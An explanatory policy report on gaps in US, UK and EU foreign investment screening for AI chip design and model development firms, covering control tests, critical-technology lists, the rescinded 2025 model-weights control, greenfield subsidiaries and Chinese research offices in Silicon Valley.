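# Gaps in Foreign Investment Screening for AI Chip Design and Model Development Firms

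## What do investment screening rules control, and what counts as a gap?

Investment screening is a government's review of foreign investments for threats to national security. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) conducts these reviews. It consists of nine federal departments and offices and is chaired by the Treasury. Its early cases mainly concerned defence suppliers, but it now names semiconductors and artificial intelligence (AI) among its key sectors, which include companies that design AI chips or train AI models.

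Officials screen transactions in which a foreign investor buys shares, takes a board seat or acquires a business, and decide whether to allow them. But a foreign company can also gain the ability to design a chip or train a model without buying anything from the target's owners. It can open a subsidiary nearby, sign a licence or hire the engineers. A government that would have blocked a takeover may have no power to review these transfers.

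### Inbound screening, outbound rules and export controls

Inbound screening is government review of foreign investment in a country, with power to block, undo or put conditions on it. Outbound investment rules ban investments abroad by a country's own investors, or require government review or notice of them. Export controls require a licence before certain goods, software or technical information leave the country, regardless of who owns the company sending them or whether any investment is involved. Under US law, if a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national working in the United States, the release also counts as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export.

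A different event triggers each law. A foreign company that buys a Californian chip designer can trigger inbound screening. A Californian venture fund that buys into a chip designer in Shanghai can trigger the outbound rule. An engineer who emails controlled chip design files (the code and layouts that describe a chip before manufacture) from California to Shanghai can trigger export controls, even if no investment is involved.

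### A short history

President Gerald Ford set up CFIUS in 1975 to monitor foreign investment, according to the think tank CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*. In 1988, Congress was worried about Japanese purchases of defence-related firms and passed the Exon-Florio amendment, which added the power to block deals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA) extended the committee's reach beyond takeovers to some minority stakes and property purchases.

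The European Union's first screening regulation, from 2019, let national governments and the European Commission exchange information and comment on one another's cases, but it did not require any country to screen. According to the preamble of its replacement, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026), problematic investors could enter the single market through countries without screening. The European Commission's *EU strengthens its foreign investment screening framework* (2026) says the new regulation makes screening mandatory in every member state. The new rules apply from 17 January 2028, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026).

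The United Kingdom's National Security and Investment Act, passed in 2021, lets ministers call in acquisitions for review. In August 2023 the United States issued an executive order on American investment in Chinese semiconductor, quantum and AI companies. The resulting programme took effect on 2 January 2025, and Congress gave it a statutory basis that December, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026).

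### One firm and five tests

These laws are easier to compare using a hypothetical firm with 40 employees that designs AI accelerators (chips specialised for training and running AI models) and trains its own model. A foreign-controlled company wants the firm's capabilities. It could buy the firm's shares, build a rival team in a new subsidiary in the same city (a greenfield investment), license the chip designs and the model, or hire the engineers to work remotely without acquiring the firm's shares or office.

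Any investment rule consists of five tests, and a plan must meet the first four before the government can use the remedy in the fifth.

1. Who is the investor? Incorporation does not settle this. The law firm Pillsbury points out that a company organised in the United States can still be a "foreign person" if a foreign individual, entity or government has enough control over it. The EU's 2019 regulation covered only investments made directly from outside the Union, so a buyer could act through a European subsidiary; the 2026 regulation brings those subsidiaries in.
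2. What does the target do? For a takeover, US law requires only that the target be a US business. For a minority stake, the target must work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Lawyers shorten this to a "TID US business".
3. What kind of transaction is it? A rule may cover takeovers, minority stakes, joint ventures, new subsidiaries, contracts or some mixture of them.
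4. Which technology is involved? Legal lists decide this, and many of the US entries come from export control law.
5. What remedy follows? Officials may clear a deal, attach conditions to it (known as mitigation), prohibit it or force a sale after the event. An outbound rule may require no more than a notice.

The four plans for the 40-person firm have the same investor, target and technology. They differ in the kind of transaction, which alone can determine whether anyone reviews them.

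The EU regulation requires approval before closing for investments in sensitive targets on its list, which includes developers of semiconductors and of certain AI technologies. According to its preamble, this is because such investments could provide "irreversible access" to critical technologies, and intervening afterwards would be ineffective.

### How CFIUS reviews a deal

The parties to a deal usually start the process by submitting either a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days, or a full notice, which opens a 45-day review. If concerns remain after the review, CFIUS can investigate for another 45 days, with a 15-day extension in extraordinary circumstances. It can then send the case to the president, who has 15 days to decide. To block a deal, the president must find credible evidence that the foreign party might harm national security and conclude that no other law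 gives adequate power to deal with the risk.

Filing is voluntary in most cases, but it is mandatory when a foreign government acquires a substantial interest in a TID business, and in certain deals for businesses whose critical technology would need an export licence. In 2025, 51 of the 140 declarations came from parties that had to file, according to the law firm Wiley's analysis, *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Other parties file to gain a "safe harbour", because the committee does not normally reopen a deal it has cleared but can review an unfiled one at any time.

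During the review, officials weigh together the threat from the investor, the vulnerability of the business and the consequences if the investor exploits that vulnerability. For the 40-person firm, the threat would depend on the buyer's ties to a foreign government, and the vulnerability would depend on the firm's chip designs and model. The firm's work would attract attention. In its report to Congress for 2025, CFIUS lists businesses that "design integrated circuits" among those whose sale can raise security concerns.

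Prohibition is rare. The Congressional Research Service counts 11 presidential orders to date, four of them involving semiconductor companies, and two never took effect. In 2025 the committee handled 347 filings, 207 of them full notices. It investigated 114 of the notices and adopted mitigation for 25. Parties abandoned seven deals because they could not resolve the committee's concerns or would not accept its terms. Chinese acquirers accounted for eight of that year's filings about critical technology companies, compared with 20 for Japanese acquirers. The low Chinese figure could mean that screening deters Chinese buyers or that they have found other routes. Filing statistics cannot distinguish between these explanations because they do not cover new subsidiaries or hired teams.

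### Control, and influence short of control

One of CFIUS's two main grounds for reviewing an investment in a company is foreign control of a US business. The regulation, *§ 800.208 Control* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal rules), defines control as the power, "whether or not exercised", to decide important matters affecting an entity. Sources of that power include shares, special shares, board seats and "contractual arrangements". Several of the important matters the regulation lists bear directly on an AI firm: moving its research facilities, choosing new business lines, setting policy for its confidential technical information, and appointing or dismissing employees with access to critical technology.

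The regulation sets no percentage threshold for control. In one of its examples, a foreign fund that buys 7 percent of a company's votes and the right to terminate its significant contracts has control. In another, a foreign company that buys 13 percent and gets one of seven board seats and some standard protections for minority shareholders does not have control.

The other ground is a non-controlling investment that brings access or influence. Under the rule in FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*, a stake in a TID business qualifies if it gives the investor any one of the following:

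- access to material nonpublic technical information;
- a seat on the board, an observer's place, or the right to nominate a director;
- a part, beyond voting its shares, in decisions about the use, development, acquisition or release of critical technology.

Technical information here means information needed to design, develop, test or make a critical technology. FindLaw's *§ 31.800.232 Material nonpublic technical information* gives the example of a fund that learns a company has completed a prototype but receives no technical details, and so has not gained access to such information. An investor who received the 40-person firm's chip design files almost certainly would have, if the chip counts as a critical technology. But the rule applies only to investments, so a licensee who received the same files and took no stake would fall outside it.

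Treasury's 17 worked examples of what does and does not count as a foreign takeover, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 800.301*, provide a first answer for each plan. The share purchase is the easy case. A buyer acquires control if it purchases all the shares, even if it keeps the American directors in place, or if it purchases half of them, even if it promises not to vote its shares for ten years.

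A new subsidiary falls outside the takeover rule. In Treasury's example, a foreign company arranges the finance, builds a plant, hires personnel and buys the technology it needs, and none of this counts as acquiring a US business.

The licence is harder to classify. Treasury's nearest example is a sale. A foreign company that buys only a US firm's proprietary software has not bought a US business, but it has if it also acquires the customer lists, advertising material, trademarks, domain names and similar assets. This distinction fits AI badly, although it makes sense for ordinary commerce, where customers and a brand are much of what makes a business. Most of a trained model's value to a rival may be in one file, and the rival has little use for assets such as the domain name.

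Staff and know-how count when they come with other assets. In one example, a manufacturer stopped production a week before a foreign company bought substantially all of its assets. The workers, know-how and customer relationships also moved to the buyer, and the purchase counted as a takeover. None of the 17 examples involves a buyer that hires the staff without acquiring other assets.

### What there is to transfer

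Under the EU regulation, authorities are to consider effects on intangible assets such as trade secrets, algorithms and processes, and on companies and infrastructure. For an AI firm, those assets and the people and machines that use them fall into six categories.

| Part of the capability | Can someone copy it? | Can a government or seller get it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design files | Yes, as files | No; the recipient can return one copy and keep another |
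| Model weights, the numbers learned in training that make a model work | Yes, as files | No |
| Training code | Yes, as files | No |
| Know-how, such as how to verify a chip or run a large training job | Partly; much of it passes between people at work | No |
| People | No | Sometimes; an engineer can change jobs again, but colleagues keep what they have learned |
| Computing power | No | Often, if the user rents it; rarely, once chips have shipped |

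The parts also depend on one another. Chip design files are of little use without a factory willing to make the chip, and training code needs computing power and people who can tell why a run has failed. Model weights come closest to working alone, since anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Transferring one part therefore does not always transfer the capability, and a buyer who wants to produce the next chip, not just copy the current one, will usually want the engineers.

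Investment remedies work better for some of these items than for others. A forced sale returns shares, offices and equipment to acceptable owners, but it does not delete copied files or erase what engineers have learned. Rented computing power is easier to withdraw than files or knowledge because the provider can switch it off.

### Three kinds of gap

People use "gap" for different problems that need different fixes. Lawmakers may have deliberately excluded a type of transaction. The text may be too vague to show whether it covers a deal. Or the law may clearly cover a deal that nobody reports to the authorities.

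The best-documented deliberate exclusion dates from 2018. An early version of FIRRMA would have let CFIUS review cases in which a US critical technology company gave a foreign person "both intellectual property and associated support" through any type of arrangement, such as a joint venture. The clause, which the legal news service JD Supra reproduces, exempted ordinary customer relationships. It could well have covered the licence in the 40-person example, at least if the firm's engineers had helped the licensee use the designs. US technology companies strongly resisted the proposal, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. Steptoe's *CFIUS Reform* reports that critics argued it would disadvantage US investors abroad and duplicate existing export controls. The Senate Banking Committee replaced the clause with a new export control process for "emerging" and "foundational" technologies,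 described in Covington's *CFIUS Developments* (2018).

Congress deliberately assigned technology contracts to export controls. The American Action Forum's *The Current Status of Reforms to the Foreign Investment Review Process* makes this point about joint ventures in particular. Excluding these contracts from CFIUS review leaves a gap only if export controls don't cover the same transfer. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA)* notes that technologies officials identify as emerging or foundational under export controls also become critical technologies for CFIUS. If officials are slow to list a technology, both systems can therefore miss it.

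Greenfield investment is also a deliberate exclusion. The EU regulation lets each member state decide whether to screen it. The US exclusion may not last because the Trump administration's 2025 investment policy directs officials to consider wider powers over new ventures, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026).

Unclear definitions create a different problem, and "control" is the main example. Pillsbury says the committee's approach "eschews bright lines", and under the regulation the committee considers minority rights case by case unless they are on a short list of safe ones. Suppose a foreign customer owns no shares in the 40-person firm but pays for its next chip in return for the right to approve its product plans. This gives the customer a contractual say over something close to "new business lines", but none of the examples in the definition involves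 a party with no ownership interest. The EU text goes a little further, since its preamble lists contracts and "leverage resulting from supplier relationships" as possible sources of influence. Vagueness is useful here because investors could stop just short of a precise threshold, while a flexible one lets officials consider how much power a deal actually confers. But it also leaves honest parties unsure whether to file.

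The remaining kind of gap is in detection. In 2025 CFIUS identified thousands of potential deals that nobody had filed. It investigated 90 of them, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested nine filings. The rate of missed cases can't be calculated from these figures, because many of the deals may have been harmless or outside its jurisdiction, and CFIUS does not say how many it ruled out before choosing the 90. Still, with so few deals investigated, much depends on the first sift, which draws on tips, media reports, commercial databases and classified reporting. A small private company that sells a minority stake may not appear in any of these sources.

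Governments can still act on a deal they discover after it closes. In 2025 President Trump ordered the Chinese-owned company Suirui to give up Jupiter Systems, a US maker of audiovisual equipment, after the purchase had closed without CFIUS review. The US power to do this has no time limit. In the EU, the Commission and other member states will have 15 months from completion to raise concerns about a deal that the host country did not notify to them. But the buyer owns the company in the meantime, and a few weeks would be enough to copy an AI firm's files.

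## Which chip designers and model developers do screening laws cover?

Screening laws in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all cover companies that design AI chips, but they cover model developers less consistently. A company that trains a general-purpose model, one that writes, codes and analyses images, may have no duty to tell a government that a foreign buyer is taking it over.

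Part of the reason is that governments have controlled exports of advanced chips for decades, so the people who wrote investment rules could borrow existing technical definitions. They had no comparable definition of an advanced AI model until the 2020s, and they still disagree about whether to define one by its purpose, its abilities or the computing power used to train it.

### Critical technologies in US law

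The target's technology matters for minority stakes and for the duty to file because both depend on whether the target is a TID US business. A company can qualify as one through critical technology, infrastructure or personal data. Mondaq's *Treasury Issues Long Awaited Proposed CFIUS Regulations*, which describes the rules as first proposed, lists the qualifying activities for critical technology as producing, designing, testing, manufacturing, fabricating or developing it. Design alone is enough, which matters because most AI chip companies are "fabless", meaning they design chips and pay another company to make them.

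A company does not become a TID business just by buying a listed product. FindLaw reproduces an example from the infrastructure side of the rules, in which the company that supplies a specialised alloy is a TID business, but the company that buys the alloy and resells it to a defence contractor is not. A model developer that rents controlled chips for a training run is in a similar position to the reseller, since it uses the technology without designing or making it.

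The eCFR's *§ 800.215 Critical technologies* defines critical technologies mostly by reference to other lists and does not mention artificial intelligence. The definition covers weapons on the US Munitions List, nuclear equipment and facilities, certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, some items on the Commerce Control List, and the emerging and foundational technologies that Congress told officials to identify in 2018.

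Whether an AI firm's technology counts as critical usually depends on the Commerce Control List, the US export control list for goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. A listed item counts as a critical technology only if officials control it for certain reasons, which include national security, nuclear nonproliferation and regional stability. Unlisted items do not count under this heading.

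Powerful AI chips count. Entry 3A090 on the list covers high-performance chips, and related entries cover the technology needed to develop them. The main measure is total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. A chip that performs 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for example, scores 6,400. Chips that score 4,800 or more fall within the entry, as do some lower-scoring chips whose performance is high enough relative to their area. Small chips for doorbell cameras would score far lower, and their designer might not be a TID business.

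Model developers have no equivalent long-standing entry on the list, but some qualify on other grounds. The list controls certain encryption software for national security reasons, so a developer that wrote such software for its own service could be a TID business even if its model was unlisted. A developer could also qualify because of the personal data it holds. FindLaw's example is a credit reporting agency that keeps consumer reports on more than a million people. A developer with medical records on that scale might also qualify. Ordinary chatbot conversations fit less well, because the rules on private messages concern services meant for communication between users.

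### Who must file, and who may be reviewed anyway

The export licence test for compulsory filing depends on the technology, the buyer and certain owners of the buyer. The same chip designer can therefore face a compulsory filing if the buyer is Chinese and a voluntary one if the buyer comes from a country that could receive the designs without a licence. Compulsory filings are due at least 30 days before closing, and the maximum fine for failing to file is $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

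CFIUS can review many more deals than parties are required to report. For example, it can investigate a foreign takeover of a model developer that has no critical technology, even though the parties need not file unless some other filing duty applies.

The committee cannot review a non-controlling stake in a developer outside the TID class. An investor could take 10 percent of such a company, sit on its board and read its training code without review, as long as those rights did not amount to control.

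### The 2025 control on model weights

For four months in 2025, screening laws looked set to cover the largest model developers as well as the chip designers. In January the outgoing Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a Commerce Department rule mainly about chip exports. The rule also added an entry to the Commerce Control List, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. The entry excluded models whose weights the developer had published. Exporters had until 15 May to comply.

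The entry would have affected investment as well as exports. Officials based it on regional stability, and items listed for that reason count as critical technologies. A developer above the threshold would therefore have become a TID business, foreign minority stakes in it would have become reviewable, and some of its investors would have had to file.

On 13 May, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The department promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement rule, but had not issued a replacement by the end of 2025.

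Only a published rule can amend the Commerce Control List, so an announcement alone leaves the entry in place. The CFIUS definition of critical technologies covers items "included on" the list, whether or not anyone enforces the control. Until a formal notice deletes the entry, a cautious lawyer could reasonably advise a developer above the threshold to treat its weights as a critical technology.

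The Commerce Department can also require a licence without changing the export control list, by writing to a company about particular items or destinations. Such a letter could stop a developer from sending its model weights abroad, but it would not in itself make the weights a critical technology. A foreign investor could therefore still buy a minority stake in the developer without review.

### The UK definitions

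British law makes notification compulsory in 17 sectors and allows the government to call in other deals. It applies to buyers of any nationality, including British ones. Of the deals called in during 2025–26, 52 percent involved UK-associated buyers, 30 percent Chinese buyers and 23 percent American buyers, with some deals involving more than one nationality, according to *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a September 2026 commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank.

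A buyer must notify the government when its shares or votes in a company in one of the sectors pass 25 percent, pass 50 percent or reach 75 percent. It must also notify if it gains the right to pass or block any class of company resolution, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK Government Confirms Changes to NSIA Mandatory Notification Sectors* (2026). If the buyer closes the deal without approval, the acquisition is void. The regulations in *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021) define the sectors and count only activities carried on in the United Kingdom, so a foreign developer with British customers but no British operations would not be covered.

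The chip definitions fit AI accelerator companies very closely. The computing hardware rules cover owning, creating, supplying or exploiting intellectual property relating to processing units and their designs. *Schedule 6 Computing hardware* defines a processing unit to include graphics processors and "a specialist processor for artificial intelligence applications", with no performance threshold. The advanced materials rules separately cover "chip and device design", so one company can fall into two sectors.

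The AI definition begins just as broadly. Under *Schedule 3 Artificial intelligence*, AI is technology for programming or training a device or software to perceive environments through data, interpret data with processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities", and make recommendations, predictions or decisions, all to achieve a specific objective. Cognitive abilities include reasoning, communication and planning. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, easily meet this definition.

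But a company also has to research AI, or develop or produce things that use it, for at least one of these purposes:

- identifying or tracking objects, people or events;
- advanced robotics;
- cyber security.

A company that trains face-recognition software clearly qualifies for screening. A company that trains a general-purpose model is harder to classify, because customers may use the model to look for software flaws even though the company does not intend that use. If the company sells the model to corporate security teams, an acquirer almost certainly has to notify the government. The acquirer can reasonably argue that notification is not required if the company instead sells a writing assistant built on the same weights.

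Ministers plan to change the definitions of both sectors. They consulted from July to October 2025, received 41 responses and published their decisions in March 2026 in the UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2026). On 28 September 2026, RUSI described the changes as still awaiting the necessary secondary legislation, so the 2021 definitions still applied then.

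The government will merge the computing hardware rules and the semiconductor part of the advanced materials rules into a new chip sector, which will also cover advanced packaging and more of the design process. Some respondents wanted to exclude mature chips, but the government refused to narrow a definition it calls "intentionally broad".

The July 2025 proposal's AI changes may matter more. They would add companies whose development work "creates or improves the capabilities of AI", among other outcomes, and drop companies that only use off-the-shelf AI as an internal tool. Training a new general-purpose model improves AI capabilities whatever customers later do with it, so this wording would largely remove the problem of purpose.

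After respondents objected that the draft was still too broad, the government agreed to limit the relevant condition to companies that create or modify AI systems. It will exclude companies that use licensed third-party systems, as well as some routine modifications and testing. If the final regulations keep this approach, the compulsory sector will probably, for the first time, include British developers of general-purpose models that have no link to security, tracking or robotics.

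### The EU's minimum list

The Council of the EU adopted the revised screening regulation on 8 June 2026, following the European Parliament's approval on 19 May. It entered into force on 16 July and applies from 17 January 2028. Deals already completed or under review on that date stay outside it. All 27 member states had screening laws of their own by the time of adoption, Cyprus's having come into operation in April 2026, so the larger change is a common list of targets that every country must screen before closing. The list covers companies active in:

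- dual-use items (civilian goods with possible military uses) and military goods;
- semiconductor, quantum and certain AI technologies;
- transport, energy and digital infrastructure that the host country has assessed as critical;
- strategic raw materials;
- central parts of the financial system, such as securities depositories and operators of payment systems;
- voting systems and voter databases.

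Greenfield projects are exempt from this requirement. Member states can add other sectors, and they set the shareholding thresholds themselves.

The semiconductor category in the European Union text covers "any technology or know-how related to" chip design, including the design of graphics processors, logic chips and the reusable circuit blocks that designers license to one another. It also covers chip design software. Like the British definition, the category has no performance threshold.

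The AI category is narrower. It applies to companies that research or develop the listed technologies, not those that only use or sell them. Its two branches both use terms from the EU's AI Act of 2024. The first covers "general-purpose AI models" or AI systems based on them, if they are "suitable for the development of space or defence application". The second covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and AI systems based on them. The law firm Sheppard calls the category "deliberately narrow" in National Law Review's *Harmonised, But Not Uniform* (2026).

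The first branch is ambiguous because the words about space and defence could describe both the models and the systems, or only the systems. On the second reading, the category would include every general-purpose model. Sheppard's lawyers apply the qualification to both, and the structure of the text supports them, because the second branch would not need to list models with systemic risk if the first already covered every general-purpose model.

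The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the withdrawn US threshold. The European Commission can also designate models below that level. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a start-up sold shortly before its first release might argue that it has no general-purpose model yet. The authorities could reasonably reply that the investment regulation covers companies that are researching or developing the technology.

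National authorities must be able to call in deals outside the compulsory list for at least 15 months and at most five years after closing. If the parties should have sought approval and did not, the minimum is 24 months. The call-in power covers only investments within the scope of the country's own screening law, so a country that adopts only the minimum list may have no power over the sale of an unlisted model developer.

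Changing the list will be slow. The Commission can update some of the regulation's annexes by itself, but not the one that contains the AI category. Its first evaluation of the list is due by January 2031. However, the AI Act lets the Commission adjust the threshold for systemic risk, and doing so would probably also change what the investment rules cover.

### Classifying the 40-person firm

Suppose the example firm's accelerator is the chip that scores 6,400 on the US measure. Suppose also that its model has 30 billion parameters (another word for weights) and that the firm trained it on 6 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. A standard estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token:

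6 × (30 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (6 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

The model's training compute is about a ninth of the EU threshold for systemic risk and about a ninetieth of the threshold in the withdrawn US entry. Commission guidance uses 10<sup>23</sup> operations as a rough marker of a general-purpose model, so the model probably counts as one. The table assumes that the two businesses are separate companies, each located in the jurisdiction concerned, and that a private foreign company is taking over each one completely.

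| Law | Chip business | Model business | Can officials review the model deal if nobody files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The score exceeds 4,800, so the company designs a critical technology. The parties must file if sending that technology to the buyer would need a licence. | The model is too small even for the withdrawn entry. Without controlled encryption software or large stores of sensitive data, the company is not a TID business and filing is voluntary. | Yes, with no time limit |
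| United Kingdom | The company owns designs for a specialist AI processor. The buyer must notify. | The buyer must notify if the company works on tracking, robotics or cyber security. Otherwise it probably need not under the 2021 definitions. | Yes, within six months of learning of the deal and normally five years of closing |
| European Union, from January 2028 | Chip design is on the list at any level of performance. The buyer needs approval first. | The model falls below the presumption of systemic risk. The buyer needs approval first if the model is suitable for space or defence work. | Only if national law covers the company; then for at least 15 months |

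How many developers the EU regulation covers depends largely on the word "suitable", which the regulation does not define. A general-purpose model that can write software and interpret satellite images is arguably suitable for defence work even if nobody designed it for that. The narrow category will include most serious developers if national authorities take this view, but few if they expect some sign of adaptation for military use. The 27 authorities could also read the word differently from one another.

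The American result changes when one company both designs chips and develops models. TID status applies to the whole company, so the chip designs would bring foreign minority investments under review even if the investors cared only about the model. Investments in a rival that had trained an identical model but designed no chips would not face this review. This difference is hard to defend as policy, because sharing the model's weights carries the same risk in both cases.

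### Narrow lists and overloaded reviewers

The argument for broader lists is that training a general-purpose model does not fix its uses, so a list organised by purpose depends on facts that may change after the sale. For example, the same weights can run a writing assistant and later be used to search for software vulnerabilities.

Thresholds based on computing power avoid this problem and are objective and easy to check. Some respondents to the British consultation asked for them. But they become outdated because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training. They are also a poor measure of the value of a team, which a buyer may want even if the company's own model is small.

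The usual objection to broad lists is that they make the important cases harder to spot. Respondents warned that the British draft would capture routine, low-risk business activities. This concern was reasonable, because so many companies now use AI that a definition based on use would cover much of the economy. Baker McKenzie expects the EU's new list and call-in powers to produce more filings, including precautionary ones from parties unsure whether the rules apply to them.

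British figures give some idea of the burden. The government reviewed 847 notifications in 2023–24 and 1,220 in 2025–26, and called in about 4.4 percent of them in both years. The other 95.6 percent in 2025–26 went ahead without further action, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). Only nine deals that year ended in a final order, which ministers use to impose conditions on a deal or block it.

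These numbers support the complaint that most filings are harmless. They do not show that reviewers are overwhelmed, since the government says it clears most deals within 30 working days. A steady call-in rate is also weak evidence of how well the screening works, because a team that was missing dangerous deals could have the same rate. For companies, a six-week review can be a long wait, especially for a 40-person start-up that needs the buyer's money to pay its staff.

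The burden depends mainly on whether a list covers the companies that make AI or the companies that use it. The government estimated that the sector changes proposed in 2025 would together result in anywhere from 10 fewer to 35 more notifications a year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Even the higher figure is less than 3 percent of the 2025–26 total. Far fewer companies train their own general-purpose models than use other people's, so governments could probably require filings from all the developers without overwhelming anyone.

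## Why do new subsidiaries often escape review?

A list of sensitive technologies matters only if the investor does something the law counts as an investment. A foreign company that opens its own laboratory in the United States does not acquire an existing business, so CFIUS usually cannot review it, even if the laboratory designs AI chips. Australia and Canada do review some new businesses. Canada has used this power to order TikTok and the camera maker Hikvision to close their Canadian companies, although it later allowed TikTok's to stay.

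### What counts as an existing business

CFIUS can review a company transaction only if it involves a US business. Besides takeovers and minority stakes, its powers cover certain changes in an existing investor's rights, according to the Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Transactions by Foreign Persons Involving Real Estate* (2020). A foreign company that incorporates a subsidiary in California creates a US business, but control doesn't change hands because the parent has had it from the start. Hiring doesn't count as a takeover either, even if the subsidiary grows from 4 engineers to 400.

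The worked examples in the Treasury Department's *Transactions that are covered control transactions* show where greenfield investment stops.

| What the foreign company does | Can CFIUS review it as a takeover? |
|---|---|
| Sets up a subsidiary, builds a plant, hires staff and buys technology | No |
| Buys an empty warehouse | No |
| Buys the same warehouse with its staff, customer list, equipment and software | Yes |
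| Buys assets that the seller runs as a business, to start a business abroad | Yes |
| Gains possible control of a start-up that has already incorporated, hired staff and rented an office | Yes |
| Puts money and staff into a joint venture to which a US partner contributes only land and equipment | No |
| Forms the same joint venture, but the partner adds intellectual property and other intangible assets that complete a business | Yes |
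| Buys another foreign company's US branch office | Yes |

CFIUS can review an acquisition of assets as a takeover only if the assets together make up a business. Suppose the 40-person firm fails. A foreign company that only rents its empty office has not acquired a business. If the company also hires the engineers and acquires the test equipment and chip design files, it almost certainly has, even if it plans to move everything abroad.

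Treasury gives no example for cases in between, such as a new subsidiary that rents the office, buys some of the equipment at auction and offers jobs to 30 of the engineers. CFIUS can also review a transaction that the parties designed to evade its rules. That power would help if the parties had split one purchase into pieces, but much less if the engineers had simply answered job advertisements.

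In the start-up example, timing matters. If two American engineers incorporate a company, hire a colleague and rent an office before a foreign investor takes control, CFIUS can review the deal. If the investor incorporates the company and then hires those three people, it gets the same team through a greenfield investment.

The exemption also covers only the founder. If the foreign parent later sells its laboratory to another foreign company, CFIUS can review the sale, as it can with any other US business.

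### Property near sensitive sites

Since 2020, CFIUS has had a separate power to review a foreign person's purchase or lease of real estate at certain ports and airports, or near military bases and other sensitive government sites, even if the deal doesn't include a business. Treasury notes in its greenfield example that this power may apply.

Property reviews under the Treasury Department's *31 CFR Part 802* focus on the site, and officials consider how "the nature of the covered real estate" exposes national security to harm. A chip laboratory beside a naval base could face review because of what its staff might observe there, while the same laboratory in an ordinary business park probably would not. The rules also exempt many small leases in shared office buildings. They do not protect the area around AI companies' offices, even though another AI company has more to learn there than near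 a naval base.

### Chinese research offices in Silicon Valley

Huawei's American research company, Futurewei, spent about ten years on the campus of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Futurewei was founded in 2001 and has around 400 employees, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia and a Huawei subsidiary shared a building*. It held the main lease on three buildings in Santa Clara and rented space to Nvidia until Nvidia bought out the lease in 2024. These details come from a September letter to Futurewei from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025).

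The letter lists evidence that Futurewei still does research for Huawei. Futurewei has obtained more than 100 US patents since 2020, and according to trade press reports, its chief scientist developed graphics components for HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system. The letter also repeats allegations from a 2018 civil complaint that Futurewei told employees to register under fake company names for a closed Facebook telecommunications meeting, that their reports went to executives in China, and that staff used consulting work with US start-ups to collect confidential information.

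The committee argued that Futurewei's location might have exposed it to Nvidia's technology and plans, but presented no evidence that Futurewei had passed Nvidia's chip designs to Huawei. Nvidia says its operations were isolated from Futurewei's. The committee also asked whether Futurewei had recruited from Nvidia or worked on AI, graphics processors or Huawei's semiconductors. Congress evidently still did not know the answers after Futurewei's office had been open for 24 years.

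Other laws did apply to the company. In 2020 prosecutors charged Futurewei alongside Huawei with racketeering and conspiracy to steal trade secrets, and the US Air Force suspended it from federal contracting. Neither step required the laboratory to close. On 24 November 2026 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, including conspiracy to steal trade secrets, but acquitted it of racketeering (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*). Three affiliates were also found guilty (Frank, 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*). Huawei plans to appeal. The thefts both reports describe involved products such as Cisco's router software and a T-Mobile testing robot, not AI chips or models.

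In 2019 a Texas jury found that Huawei had misappropriated technology from CNEX Labs, a Californian storage chip start-up, but had not benefited from it, according to Evertiq's *Federal Court* (2019). The jury awarded no damages. Huawei had started the lawsuit by accusing CNEX and its co-founder Ronnie Huang, a former Futurewei employee, of stealing its secrets and poaching its staff. Cheng and Grimes (2019), in *Another Stain, Albeit an Inexpensive One, on Huawei’s Trade Secret Practices*, report that the jury rejected the theft claim but found that Huang had breached his employment contract. Engineers at a foreign laboratory may go on to found local companies, so know-how can leave the laboratory as well as enter it.

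The AI teams are newer. *Chinese tech groups build AI teams in Silicon Valley* (*Financial Times*, November 2024) described ByteDance researchers in California working on its Doubao language model with colleagues in China. Some members of an AI team at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, split their time between the Bay Area and Beijing. TrendForce reported that Alibaba was also recruiting and had approached people with experience at OpenAI. A year later, zhangxinyue (2025) reported that ByteDance's US teams were collaborating with teams in China and Singapore.

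These offices could also give a Chinese company access to computing power that it could not get at home. In 2024 export controls barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but no US rule stopped the American units of Chinese companies from using those chips in US data centres, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese tech groups build AI teams in Silicon Valley*.

When researchers in two countries build the same model, some know-how almost certainly passes between them. The public reports do not show which training code or model weights crossed the Pacific, or how much the Californian staff contributed. They also do not suggest the sharing was illegal, and much of it may have involved technology that export controls did not cover.

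### The 2025 promise and what followed

In his *Memorandum on America First Investment Policy* of 21 February 2025, President Trump said his administration would seek to strengthen CFIUS's authority over greenfield investments and to limit foreign adversaries' access to American talent and operations in sensitive fields, especially AI. The memorandum lists China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro government in Venezuela as foreign adversaries.

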